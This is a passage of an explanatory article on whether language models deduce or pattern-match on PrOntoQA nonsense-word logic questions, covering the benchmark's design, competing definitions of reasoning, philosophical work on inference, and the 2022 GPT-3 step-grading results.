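# Do language models reason or pattern-match on nonsense-word deduction tasks?

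## How a nonsense-word deduction question is built

A nonsense-word deduction question is a short logic exercise about things that do not exist. It states some rules ("every wumpus is an impus"), a fact ("Max is a wumpus") and a claim to judge ("Max is an impus"), and the rules and the fact alone settle the answer. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can deduce, which means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the starting statements are true. A model asked whether cats are mammals may answer "true" only because that fact appeared many times in its training text. The questions use invented words because ordinary text contains no such fact about wumpuses and impuses.

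Saparov and He (2022) introduced the main benchmark of this kind, PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. It is a program that generates questions, so a tester can produce as many new ones as needed and set their difficulty in advance.

### Models, prompts and written steps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. To write, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. It gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which its developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Some prompts include worked examples, which are several solved questions placed before the unsolved one. The model can follow their pattern without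 any change to its parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on examples of one task. A chain of thought is the series of steps the model writes out before its answer.

Researchers have used PrOntoQA both to prompt models with examples and to fine-tune them. Saparov and He used GPT-3 models without fine-tuning them and showed them eight solved questions, with steps, before each test question. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-2 on 9,000 PrOntoQA questions. The difference matters because a model trained on thousands of questions from one generator has had far more opportunity to learn that generator's patterns than a model shown eight.

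### From a chain of concepts to a question

The PrOntoQA program works in four steps, which Saparov and He illustrate with a cat named Fae.

The program first samples an ontology, which is a set of concepts and rules about which concept falls under which. For example, the rules might be that every cat is a carnivore and every carnivore is a mammal. Concepts can also have properties, such as mammals not being cold-blooded. In the 2022 design the ontology is linear, meaning that the concepts form a single chain with no side branches. The program draws the chain at random, so it can have from 3 to 10 concepts.

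The program then builds the proof. It picks a starting concept at random, places a named individual there ("Fae is a cat") and moves up the chain, drawing one conclusion at each step ("Fae is a carnivore", then "Fae is a mammal"). It stops at a concept or a property of a concept once the proof reaches the length the tester set.

Every step of the walk uses the same rule of logic, modus ponens. In symbols:

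f(a), ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) ⊢ g(a)

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. The whole formula means that if a is an f, and every f is a g, then a is a g. A logic textbook would split this into two steps, first applying the general rule to the individual ("if Fae is a cat, Fae is a carnivore") and then drawing the conclusion, but Saparov and He treat them as one. Each application of this combined step is a hop, so a five-hop question needs five in a row. The only other step in a PrOntoQA proof is to take a statement from the question as given.

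In the third step, the program turns the ontology into English using a small set of sentence patterns. The link between cat and carnivore may become "All cats are carnivores" or "Every cat is a carnivore". The program also adds a distractor, an extra sentence that stops a solver from guessing the answer by looking for a word.

In the last step, the program builds the rest of the question from the proof. The final conclusion becomes the query, and the intermediate conclusions become a reference chain of thought. With probability one half, the program inserts or removes a "not" in the query, so the label (the right answer) is "False" about as often as "True" and blind guessing scores around 50%. The proof always shows the query to be true or false, so PrOntoQA has no label for "cannot tell".

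The sentence patterns are simple enough that a program can also convert each sentence back into the logical statement behind it. Saparov and He wanted this so they could check each step a model writes, as well as its final answer. Richer English would make checking the steps much harder.

### A question worked by hand

Here is a three-hop question in the PrOntoQA style:

> Every tumpus is loud. Tumpuses are wumpuses. Each wumpus is not red. Wumpuses are impuses. Every impus is bright. Every lorpus is not bright. Impuses are vumpuses. Max is a tumpus. True or false: Max is not bright.

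The only statement about Max is that he is a tumpus, so the proof starts there.

1. Max is a tumpus, and tumpuses are wumpuses. So Max is a wumpus.
2. Max is a wumpus, and wumpuses are impuses. So Max is an impus.
3. Max is an impus, and every impus is bright. So Max is bright.

The query is the opposite statement, so the answer is "False". The third step, from a kind of thing to a property, counts as a hop like the other two.

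Half of the sentences play no part in this proof. From "Every tumpus is loud", a solver can validly conclude that Max is loud, but that doesn't help determine whether he is bright. Similarly, a solver who has reached "Max is an impus" can validly apply "Impuses are vumpuses", but this moves past the concept whose property answers the question. So even in a chain with no branches, the solver must choose at nearly every concept between stating its property and moving up to the next kind. The sentence about lorpuses is the distractor, and it never applies because nothing makes Max a lorpus.

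### What a tester can vary

Saparov and He built three settings into the generator. The first is the number of hops, which they set to 1, 3 and 5. Longer proofs require other changes as well. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) notes that the released data stops at 4 to 5 hops and that the generator draws on only 17 concept names. To reach 64 hops, the paper replaces the part that samples ontologies and enlarges the vocabulary to 624 names and 274 adjectives. It also uses a separate solver to check every question, a sensible precaution because a single misplaced rule could change the answer.

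The second setting is the order of the sentences. In the question about Max, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, which Saparov and He call bottom-up. The top-down order reverses them, so "Every impus is bright" comes before "Wumpuses are impuses", and a solver reading from left to right meets each rule before having a use for it. The logic is the same in both orders, but top-down requires more looking back and forth.

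The third setting controls what the words refer to. A fictional ontology uses invented concept names. A true ontology uses real names arranged to match the world, and the generator picks one of three that Saparov and He wrote by hand. A false ontology arranges real names at random, which usually produces false statements such as "All mammals are cats".

Questions in the fictional and false settings have nearly the same form. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of what happens inside a model during such tasks, includes a short example of each. The fictional question has the rules "Tumpus is bright" and "Lempus is tumpus" and asks about Max, a lempus. The question with false rules has "Carnivore is spicy" and "Vertebrates are carnivores" and asks about Rex, a vertebrate. Both take two hops, and both have the answer "True".

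The rules in the false setting can be quite strange. In a sample from *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), every sheep is a feline, every feline is a snake and every snake is luminous. Alex is a sheep, so Alex is luminous. The random arrangement occasionally produces a true statement, such as "Sheep are mammals" in the same sample. To answer correctly, a solver has to follow the rules as given and ignore real facts about animals.

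Comparing results across the three kinds of ontology, with the logical form held fixed, separates what memory contributes from what the rules contribute. Memory can help with a true ontology, works against the right answer with a false one, and should not help with a fictional one.

The generator has expanded since 2022, and the questions in later papers are often messier than the original design. In the sheep example, sheep are both felines and mammals, so the chain has branches. A PrOntoQA question that Hao and colleagues reproduce places its subject, Stella, in two unrelated kinds, only one of which helps answer the question. Scores from different papers therefore do not always reflect questions of equal difficulty, even when the number of hops is the same.

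### What invented words remove, and what they leave

If a question about cats and carnivores agrees with the real world, a model may answer it correctly through deduction, stored facts or some mixture, and the score doesn't show which. For a dataset of geography questions, Saparov and Mitchell (2021), in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, replaced every place name with a fictional one so that a model could not answer from what it had learned in pretraining. Saparov's later dataset, PrOntoQA, does the same for kinds of things, so a model cannot use what it knows about animals to answer whether an "impus" is bright.

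That rules out one source of right answers. It leaves several others.

Much of the language in a nonsense-word question is still ordinary. In a fictional ontology, only the concept names are invented; the individuals have names like Max and Stella, and the properties are everyday adjectives such as "bright" or "cold". The sentence forms are even more familiar. "Every A is a B" followed by "x is an A" is among the oldest patterns in writing about logic, and a model may well have learned how such passages continue without learning a rule it could apply elsewhere. In the 2022 experiments, the prompt also included eight worked examples from the same generator as the test question, so the model had examples of the format, the style of the steps and the typical length of a proof.

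Invented words also don't remove surface cues, which are features of the text that happen to correlate with the right label. Without the sentence about lorpuses, the word "bright" would appear in only one rule in the question about Max, and anyone could find the answer by searching for that word. The distractor removes that cue, but not necessarily others.

Saparov and He put their generator and all of their models' outputs online, where the developers of later models could collect them as training text. A model that has trained on test questions may recall the answers, even if the questions use nonsense words. The usual defence is to generate new questions for each test. *PhantomWiki* (2025), which describes a program that invents fictional worlds on demand, argues for doing this in general, citing evidence that leading models do markedly worse after trivial changes to the test data.

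McGinness and Baumgartner looked for the problem in PrOntoQA. When they asked leading models about the benchmark in 2025, the models could describe it. So they replaced all the concept names, property families and personal names in the generator's script ("animal" became "angel") and reran part of their experiment. With a plain prompt, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 89.7% on the original vocabulary to 99.3% on the new one. They also retested three small models that only translated each question into formal notation for a separate logic solver. Two stayed at or near 100%, while the third, Falcon3 10B, fell from 99.7% to 93.0%.

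For Gemini, this is good evidence against dependence on memorised names. It is weaker evidence against dependence on memorised forms, because the renamed questions kept the original sentence patterns and the original way of building a proof. A model familiar with the PrOntoQA template would pass the check just as easily as one that had never seen it.

### Related tests

PrOntoQA was inspired by ProofWriter, a dataset by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020). ProofWriter's questions use real words in arbitrary rules, such as "Kind people are young", and need between zero and five steps of deduction. One version adds the label "Unknown" for claims that the rules do not settle. *LAMBADA* (2022), which uses both datasets to test a method of reasoning backwards from the query, points out that PrOntoQA has less varied language and no rules that join two conditions with "and". In exchange, Saparov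 and He gained more control over the questions, especially over whether their content matches the real world.

ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the invented vocabulary but asks the solver to choose between two kinds ("Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?") using a network of rules with many branches. Psychologists use a related task, the syllogism, in which the solver judges whether an argument is valid. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave syllogisms and other logic problems to both people and models, and wrote new items because the classic ones are widely available online. For two of their three tasks, they prepared versions that fit common belief, versions that contradict it and versions in nonsense words. In the simplest task, which is about comparisons, examples of the three are "ants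 are smaller than whales", "whales are smaller than ants" and "kleegs are smaller than feps". These versions resemble PrOntoQA's true, false and fictional ontologies, although the design comes from decades of experiments on human reasoning.

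## What "reasoning" and "pattern matching" can mean on these tasks

A model that answers "False" to the question about Max may have worked through the three hops or reached the right answer some other way. Researchers tend to call the first reasoning and the second pattern matching, but they draw the line in different places. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, criticizes Huang and Chang's 2023 survey of the field for defining reasoning as a logical and systematic process and then admitting an informal kind based on intuition and common sense. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Two people can agree on all of a model's scores and still disagree about whether it reasons. It is more useful to list the ways a model could be reaching its answers and work out how changing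 the questions would affect its score in each case.

### Five ways to reach the right answer

The simplest form of pattern matching is recall, where the model reproduces the answer to a question that appeared in its training data, or to a very similar one. If a model relies on recall, its accuracy should drop sharply on freshly generated questions and should also fall when the concepts are renamed. McGinness and Baumgartner tested the effect of renaming, and Gemini's score went up.

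A model could also use a surface cue. Without the distractor about lorpuses, it could compare the only rule about brightness with the query, find that only one contains "not", and answer "False" without working out what Max is.

Other cues are harder to spot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied SimpleLogic, a family of questions that give facts and if-then rules and ask whether a query can be proved from them. Adding a rule never destroys a proof, so a question with more rules is more likely to have a provable query, and a model could beat chance by counting sentences. Cues like this still work on new words and new questions from the same generator, but stop working when a tester breaks the correlation, for instance by balancing the number of rules across provable and unprovable queries.

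A learned sentence schema is closer to logic. The model has learned that "Every A is a B" and "x is an A" lead to "x is a B", and it can put any word in the slots, including words that were not in its training data. Renaming and distractors should not make such a model less accurate. It should make more errors when the form changes but the logic doesn't, as with the wording "Anything that is a wumpus is also an impus", rules in an unfamiliar order, or a chain longer than any in its training.

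Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make the idea of limited reach precise by defining pattern matching as safe substitution. If two fragments of input have always led to the same output in the same surroundings, a learner can swap one for the other in a new input. The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from its examples through chains of such swaps. Pattern matching gives no basis for predicting outputs beyond that coverage. To test this, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks of the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). Both functions were random tables over 50 symbols, which left substitution as the main thing a model could learn. Models learned inputs within the coverage faster when more training examples supported the swaps. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at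 chance, about 1 in 50, however long they trained.

Taken strictly, this definition implies that a model does more than pattern matching whenever it handles a word absent from its training data, since no training example shows how that word behaves. Someone who uses "pattern matching" to mean filling the slots of a schema is therefore making a different claim from Chang and colleagues.

Here, a model applies a rule if it draws the conclusion because of the logical form of the premises, and does so across the whole problem space, which is every question that could be built from the permitted ingredients. Zhang and colleagues rely on the fact that the right answer to a question does not depend on how a tester picked it. A model that has the rule should therefore do equally well on questions from a different sampling method. If its accuracy falls, it was relying on something other than the rule.

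Højer suggests how to put numbers on this. Write κ(· | x) for the probabilities a model gives to the possible continuations of a text x. The model is approximately transformation-invariant if, for every change t that preserves the logic,

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here V is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ε is a small number. Renaming the wumpuses is one such change, provided the model's output is just "True" or "False". The model is inferentially invariant for a rule such as modus ponens if, whenever y follows from x by that rule,

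κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is small as well.

Neither condition is enough alone. A model that answers "True" to everything is perfectly transformation-invariant. The problem with the inferential condition is that several conclusions can follow from the same text. The start of the question about Max implies both that he is loud and that he is a wumpus, and no model can give both continuations a probability near 1. Højer, who denies that models reason in the usual sense of the word, thinks good results on these measures would show only that a model is stable.

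When several conclusions follow, a solver must search, choosing among the valid steps to find a route to the goal. Modus ponens determines which steps are valid, but not which one to take. Saparov and He therefore grade each written step's usefulness separately from its validity. They call a step misleading if it starts from a statement in the reference proof and leads to one outside it. For example, "Max is a vumpus" follows from the rules but doesn't help settle whether he is bright. A model that can apply modus ponens but can't search should keep writing valid steps as a tester adds more side branches, and reach the goal less often.

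*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies this ability as finding paths in a network of points and links, which is equivalent to finding proofs in a very simple logic. Forward chaining can find these proofs without planning. It starts from the given facts and keeps adding whatever the rules allow, so it eventually reaches every provable statement, but it does a lot of unnecessary work.

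These descriptions can also mix. A model might use a schema for the early hops and a cue for the final label.

### Deduction is itself a match on form

A program can check proofs as reliably as anyone could want by matching patterns alone. For modus ponens, it uses the formula f(a), ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) ⊢ g(a) as a template. It compares the template with three lines of a proof and accepts them if the same word fills both places marked f, and likewise for g and a. The logic is called formal because this check doesn't depend on what the words mean.

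Modus ponens is itself a pattern, so saying that a model only matches patterns is not by itself an objection to its deductions. Any argument that fits modus ponens has a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. A surface cue does not guarantee this, and a narrow schema does so only for certain wordings. Researchers can usefully ask which patterns a model is sensitive to and how widely those patterns apply.

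Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday scenarios with two possible completions each. People picked the better completion 71% of the time, and details that should make no difference affected their accuracy. On questions about who is north of what, they scored 64% when the landmark was a distant place such as Milwaukee and 58% when it was a nearby object such as a painting. The models tended to go wrong in the same places. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. Their scenarios depend on knowledge of the world, which PrOntoQA's fictional setting tries to exclude, so the result does not apply directly to PrOntoQA. But if people also perform unevenly on equivalent questions, uneven performance can hardly show that a model isn't reasoning.

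### Hard cases for the definitions

A lookup table that lists every possible input beside its output can reproduce any function with finitely many inputs, as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*. If the length of logic questions is limited, there are finitely many of them, so a table could hold the answer to each one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version, now known as Blockhead, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares to retrieving prewritten replies from a gigantic memory. The table for logic questions would pass every test of rule-following that looks only at answers, including tests that use renaming, rewording or resampling, yet it works by recall. Saying that a model answers as it does "because of the logical form" is therefore a claim about how it produces its answers, and the answers alone can't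 establish that.

Nobody could build the full table in practice. The question about Max has about 30 billion versions, counting only the ways to choose its five concept names from the 17 in the released generator and to order its eight sentences. *Understanding AI* (2024) reports a similar argument about Blockhead, whose table would grow so fast that it is at best a logical possibility. Any table that someone could build would lack some entries, and a tester can ask about those. Yetman's example is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

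Yetman also considers a looser kind of table, which groups inputs by shared features. A translation table that grouped words by their letter pairs would put the unseen word "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it correctly. Yetman argues that such groups are learned representations of the input. This seems right for logic questions, because a table that grouped them by logical form would be hard to tell apart from a rule.

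A small logic program is the opposite case. A few lines of code can read sentences like "Every wumpus is an impus", keep a list of what follows about Max, and stop when the query or its negation turns up. The program is right at three hops and at three thousand. It applies modus ponens based on logical form and follows every side branch. Nobody would credit it with understanding, and it would fail on "Wumpuses are, without exception, impuses" unless the programmer had planned for that wording. Evidently a very simple program can follow the rules on these questions, so a model that does so has not thereby shown much general intelligence. Because the program handles proofs of any length but very few wordings, any claim about "the whole problem space" needs to state what that space includes.

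A person could also substitute words without understanding the sentences. This person has learned to find "wumpus" in two sentences and swap in "impus". Not knowing what a wumpus is doesn't matter, because the word is made up, but the person may not understand "every". A tester could check this with problems that look similar but don't support the same conclusion. For example, "Only wumpuses are impuses" and "Max is a wumpus" don't imply that Max is an impus, but a careless substituter will say that he is. It is also invalid to infer "Max is a wumpus" from "Every wumpus is an impus" and "Max is an impus". Ordinary PrOntoQA labels are poorly suited to this check because none of them means "cannot tell", but a grader who reads the written steps can still catch the invalid ones.

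A model that is right on three hops and wrong on thirty may be using a schema that only covers short chains, or it may be applying a rule with occasional slips. A model that gets each hop right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes about 94% of three-hop proofs and only 55% of thirty-hop proofs. We would expect a similar smooth decline from a careful person who sometimes loses their place. A sudden drop just past the longest chain in training looks much more like a schema. For models that answer without writing steps, the depth of the proof can itself be the limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out forward chaining, but their construction uses one layer for each step, so it only works up to a maximum depth.

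### The taking condition and Carroll's regress

Some philosophers hold that inference requires more than any of this. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an example of modus ponens: it rained last night; if it rained last night, the streets are wet; so the streets are wet. For this to be an inference, the first two beliefs must do more than cause the third. Boghossian proposes the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

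Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, defends the condition with the example of a depressive who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but this is association, not inference. Boghossian's explanation is that the depressive doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Requiring that the first thought really support the second would not solve the problem, because bad reasoning is still reasoning. Boghossian also wants to explain why we hold people responsible for how they reason but not for transitions that are merely wired in. A creature wired to pass straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem would not be making an inference either.

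A network that training has hardwired to go from "Max is a wumpus" to "Max is an impus" seems similar to this creature. By Boghossian's standard, it does not infer unless some state inside it functions as taking the premise to support the conclusion.

It is hard to say what that state could be, as Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows. Carroll's example comes from Euclid, but the same argument can be made about Max. The Tortoise accepts (A) that every wumpus is an impus and (B) that Max is a wumpus, but does not accept (Z) that Max is an impus. Achilles gets the Tortoise to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, because there is now a further statement to grant, (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each premise Achilles adds calls for another in the same way. However many premises a reasoner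 accepts, at some point it has to draw the conclusion.

If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it should not be another premise. McHugh and Way (2016) make this point in *Against the Taking Condition* and find no good account of what else the belief would do. They also doubt that children and animals, who seem able to reason, have the concept of support. Treating taking as an intuition makes it easier to see how it could be rational without a prior inference, but they think it leaves unclear how the intuition leads anyone to the conclusion. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, argues that the regress returns even if taking is not a premise, because the thinker would also have to appreciate that the first appreciation supports the conclusion, and so on. Marcus proposes that understanding the premises can by itself explain the step to the conclusion.

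Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker version, in which a transition between language-like mental representations involves implicit taking if rules built into the system's architecture guide it. The small logic program comes close to meeting that standard, and the dispute would then be about whether its strings of text are mental representations.

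Carroll's dialogue is useful here whichever side is right. A model that writes "every wumpus is an impus and Max is a wumpus, so it follows that Max is an impus" has produced something like Carroll's statement C. This adds another sentence to the text but doesn't show that the model reached its answer because of the rule.

### Which of these an experiment can test

Recall, surface cues and schemas are the easiest to test, because a model that relies on one of them should lose accuracy when the questions are changed in a particular way, and each has its own such change. Search can also be tested when the model writes out its steps and the tester controls the number of branches. If the model searches without writing anything down, its answers reveal much less.

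The claim that a model follows rules is easier to refute than to confirm. If accuracy collapses on even one fair set of questions, that is strong evidence against the claim. No number of correct answers proves it, because there are far more possible problems than any test can include, and a broad enough schema would give the same answers. Evidence from a model's internals can help by showing which features of a question drive the answer. Even then, Studdiford and Lupyan note that a system with an abstract ability may use it only some of the time, and that behaviour that looks abstract could come from parts that respond to content.

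Testing a system's answers cannot show whether it meets the taking condition, because two systems could write identical proofs even if only one of them meets it. Philosophers also do not agree on what to look for inside a system.

| What the model does | Prediction when the test changes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls an answer | Accuracy falls to chance on questions absent from training | Generate new questions with new names |
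| Uses a surface cue | New words do no harm; accuracy falls once the cue and the label come apart | Add distractors, or balance the cue across the labels |
| Applies a sentence schema | New words and distractors do no harm; unfamiliar wording, order or length does | Reword and reorder the rules; go past the training length |
| Applies a rule because of logical form | Changes that preserve the logic make no difference, apart from occasional slips | Sample the same problem space differently and include near misses; failure refutes the claim, success only supports it |
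| Searches for a route to the goal | Extra branches rarely lead to an incomplete proof | Add valid but useless branches and grade each written step |

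## Valid steps without a plan: the 2022 PrOntoQA experiment

In September 2022, Saparov and He gave PrOntoQA questions to six of OpenAI's language models and graded every sentence of their chains of thought to find out whether a model that gives the right answer also gives a proof of it. The best model usually wrote steps that followed from the rules, but it was much worse at choosing the steps that led to the answer.

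### Models and conditions

One of the six models, davinci, was the original GPT-3. The other five were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 models further on human feedback. The six ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the most capable was text-davinci-002.

After the eight worked examples in each prompt, the model had to write its own steps and finish with "True" or "False". Saparov and He used greedy decoding, which always appends the most probable next word fragment, so each prompt produced a single answer.

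The PrOntoQA study included 48 experiments of 400 questions each. Text-davinci-002 was tested in 18 of them, one for each combination of length (1, 3 or 5 hops), sentence order and kind of ontology. The other five models answered only one-hop and three-hop questions in top-down order, which made up the remaining 30 experiments. With 400 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points.

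### Grading a written step

A program converts each sentence the model wrote into a logical statement and checks whether it follows from the question and the steps already accepted. The program counts any sentence it can't parse as incorrect.

A step is strictly valid if it follows by the two moves that the reference proofs use, which are modus ponens and repeating a statement from the question. It is broadly valid if it follows but needs some other rule of logic. Saparov and He came across only one such rule in the models' answers, which joins two general statements into a third:

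∀x (f(x) → g(x)), ∀x (g(x) → h(x)) ⊢ ∀x (f(x) → h(x))

Any other step is invalid.

The program also records whether a step is atomic, meaning that it takes exactly one application of a rule, or skips over something, and whether the step is useful. A step that helps reach the goal is "correct" in the paper's terms, and a step that leaves the reference proof is misleading. A canonical step is strictly valid, atomic and correct, like every step in the worked examples.

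The question about Max can illustrate all the grades. Its relevant rules are that tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, impuses are bright and impuses are vumpuses. The proof starts from "Max is a tumpus" and must reach "Max is bright".

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Canonical | From "Max is a tumpus" to "Max is a wumpus" |
| Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | From "Max is an impus" to "Max is a vumpus" |
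| Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | From "Max is a tumpus" straight to "Max is an impus" |
| Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading | From "Max is a wumpus" straight to "Max is a vumpus" |
| Broadly valid, correct | "Every wumpus is bright" |
| Broadly valid, misleading | "Every wumpus is a vumpus" |
| Invalid | "Every impus is a wumpus" |

Only the first step of a wrong turn counts as misleading. After the model moves from impus to vumpus, further valid steps up that branch start outside the reference proof, so they don't count.

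Repeating a sentence from the question counts as a strictly valid step, so a high share of valid steps partly reflects accurate copying. In a perfect five-hop chain of thought, six of the 11 sentences only repeat statements from the question ("Max is a tumpus", "Tumpuses are wumpuses" and so on).

### When a proof counts as correct

Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps runs from the question to the right conclusion. The chain of thought can also contain useless or invalid steps, as long as the path doesn't depend on them. They use four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they accept:

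- Strict proof accuracy accepts only canonical steps.
- "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts useful steps that jump over intermediate conclusions.
- Broad proof accuracy accepts broadly valid steps, but not the jumps.
- Valid proof accuracy accepts both and is the most permissive.

Suppose a model answers the question about Max with "Max is a tumpus. Max is bright. False." This answer fails on strict proof accuracy but passes on valid proof accuracy, because "Max is bright" follows from the question, though in three hops instead of one. Under the paper's published pseudocode, any chain of thought that states the right conclusion passes on valid proof accuracy, since that conclusion always follows from the question in some number of hops.

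Saparov and He plotted label accuracy against each version of proof accuracy for all 48 experiments. Label accuracy tracked strict proof accuracy poorly and valid proof accuracy best. They concluded that strict proof accuracy may underestimate the models and that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. But a model that has just written a conclusion such as "Max is bright" will normally choose the label that follows from it. Labels and valid proof accuracy should therefore agree closely even if the steps in between are poor, which weakens the case for using label accuracy to measure reasoning. Each point in the plots is also an average over a whole experiment, so the plots don't show whether the same questions had both a right label and a right proof.

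The gap between labels and proofs was large for a different model, Meta's LLaMA-33B. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) reports its results on 500 questions of three to five hops with true ontologies. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, 87.8% of the labels were right but only 64.8% of the proofs were, so at least 23% of the questions had a right label without a correct proof.

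### What text-davinci-002 could do

Saparov and He found that only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. Among the smaller models, proof accuracy rose considerably with size and invalid steps became rarer. They could not explain why text-davinci-002 did so much better than text-davinci-001. One difference was that text-davinci-002 accepted prompts about twice as long. The original GPT-3 did at least as well as text-davinci-001, so text-davinci-001's extra training on human feedback had not obviously helped.

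Text-davinci-002 handled one-hop and three-hop questions well. As proofs got longer, it became more sensitive to sentence order. Its valid proof accuracy was 54.5% on five-hop fictional questions in top-down (reversed) order. It did slightly worse with false ontologies than with fictional ones, and considerably better with true ones.

The model's individual steps look much better than its proofs. For the five-hop fictional questions, the paper reports that 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. A step can have only one of these grades, yet the shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong or count something else. The paper also gives 93.2% as the share of canonical steps. The strictly valid and canonical shares can't both be right, because the strictly valid steps include misleading ones and most of the failed proofs contain misleading steps.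 The discrepancy is too small to change the main finding that the large majority of steps were valid.

Many proofs can still fail even with a share this high. If each of the 11 sentences in a five-hop proof independently had a 93.2% chance of being canonical, about 46% of proofs would contain only canonical steps.

### Whether 54.5% is chance

Saparov and He say that accuracy on top-down five-hop questions fell to chance. Chance is 50% for labels, but for proofs it depends on how the solver guesses.

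A solver that picks valid steps at random and never goes back would choose, at each concept, between stating the concept's property and moving up to the next kind. A five-hop question that ends in a property requires five correct choices, so this solver would complete about 3% of proofs. To match text-davinci-002's 54.5% without going back, a solver would have to make each choice correctly about 89% of the time. By this standard, text-davinci-002 was far above chance.

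However, a solver that has strayed from the correct proof can still end by writing the query or its opposite. It will be right half the time, and the result will count toward valid proof accuracy. Some of the 54.5% may be due to such luck, but the overall score doesn't show how much.

The choice of baseline also affects the claim that the other five models did no better than chance. A model that completed 40% of three-hop proofs would score below a 50% baseline but above the 12.5% expected from random choices at three forks.

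### How the proof about Alex goes wrong

Saparov and He print one failure in full. It is a five-hop question in top-down order about whether Alex is hot. The kinds form a single chain, in which each arrow stands for a rule such as "Zumpuses are tumpuses":

jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Alex is a zumpus, and dumpuses are not hot. The correct proof goes four steps up the hierarchy from zumpus to dumpus and concludes that Alex is not hot, so the answer to whether Alex is hot is "False". Most of the other kinds have irrelevant properties (zumpuses are feisty, for example), and a distractor about yumpuses mentions being hot.

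Text-davinci-002 began well and then went past the answer:

1. It correctly concluded that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. One more step would have finished the proof.
2. It then used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" to conclude that Alex is a vumpus. This is valid but misleading, because nothing further up the chain says whether Alex is hot.
3. It concluded that Alex is a numpus, which is also valid. Numpuses are at the top of the chain, and the question has no rule about what they are or what they are like.
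4. It wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", a rule it had invented, and concluded that Alex is a jompus. Jompuses are at the bottom, so the invented rule turns the chain into a loop.
5. It followed real rules from jompus to rompus and back to zumpus, where Alex had started.
6. It noted that zumpuses are feisty, concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

Alex is indeed feisty, and the model could have shown this in one hop. The question was about something else.

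The model invented a rule only after it had run out of real ones, and it ran out because of an earlier step that was logically valid. To find out how common this is, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, it was most often a valid, atomic, misleading step, by a wide margin. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid or skipped step.

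Sometimes text-davinci-002 took a misleading step and still reached the right conclusion. In general, the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

*Can LLaMa Reason?*, a blog post about a small replication, describes similar errors in Platypus2-70B-instruct, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. On 40 three-hop fictional questions, the model wrote 20 strictly correct proofs. In the other 20, the first error was a wrong branch 12 times, a skipped step six times and an invalid step twice. The model never backtracked after a wrong branch. The post suggests that the model had learned how a proof should start and end but chose the steps between effectively at random. That seems too harsh. If the model always chose the last step correctly but picked at random between two branches at each of the two forks before it, it would complete only 25% of proofs, and it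 completed 50%.

Saparov and He call the weakness a difficulty with proof planning, but these questions need very little planning. When the kinds form a single chain, a solver can check at each kind whether its property is the one in the query, state it if so, and otherwise move up. The solver never has to look more than one step ahead. When text-davinci-002 reached dumpus, the prompt contained the sentence it needed to answer the query, and that sentence included the word "hot". The model may therefore have failed to notice a relevant sentence rather than failed to plan, and the grades can't distinguish the two.

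### Two attempts to fix it

Greedy decoding might have been to blame, since the most probable next word at each point need not produce the most probable proof. So Saparov and He tried a form of self-consistency, a method that samples many answers and combines them. For each of 100 five-hop fictional questions in top-down order, they drew 40 chains of thought with some randomness in the choice of words. They scored each sample s by its average probability per token, the word fragments that the model writes:

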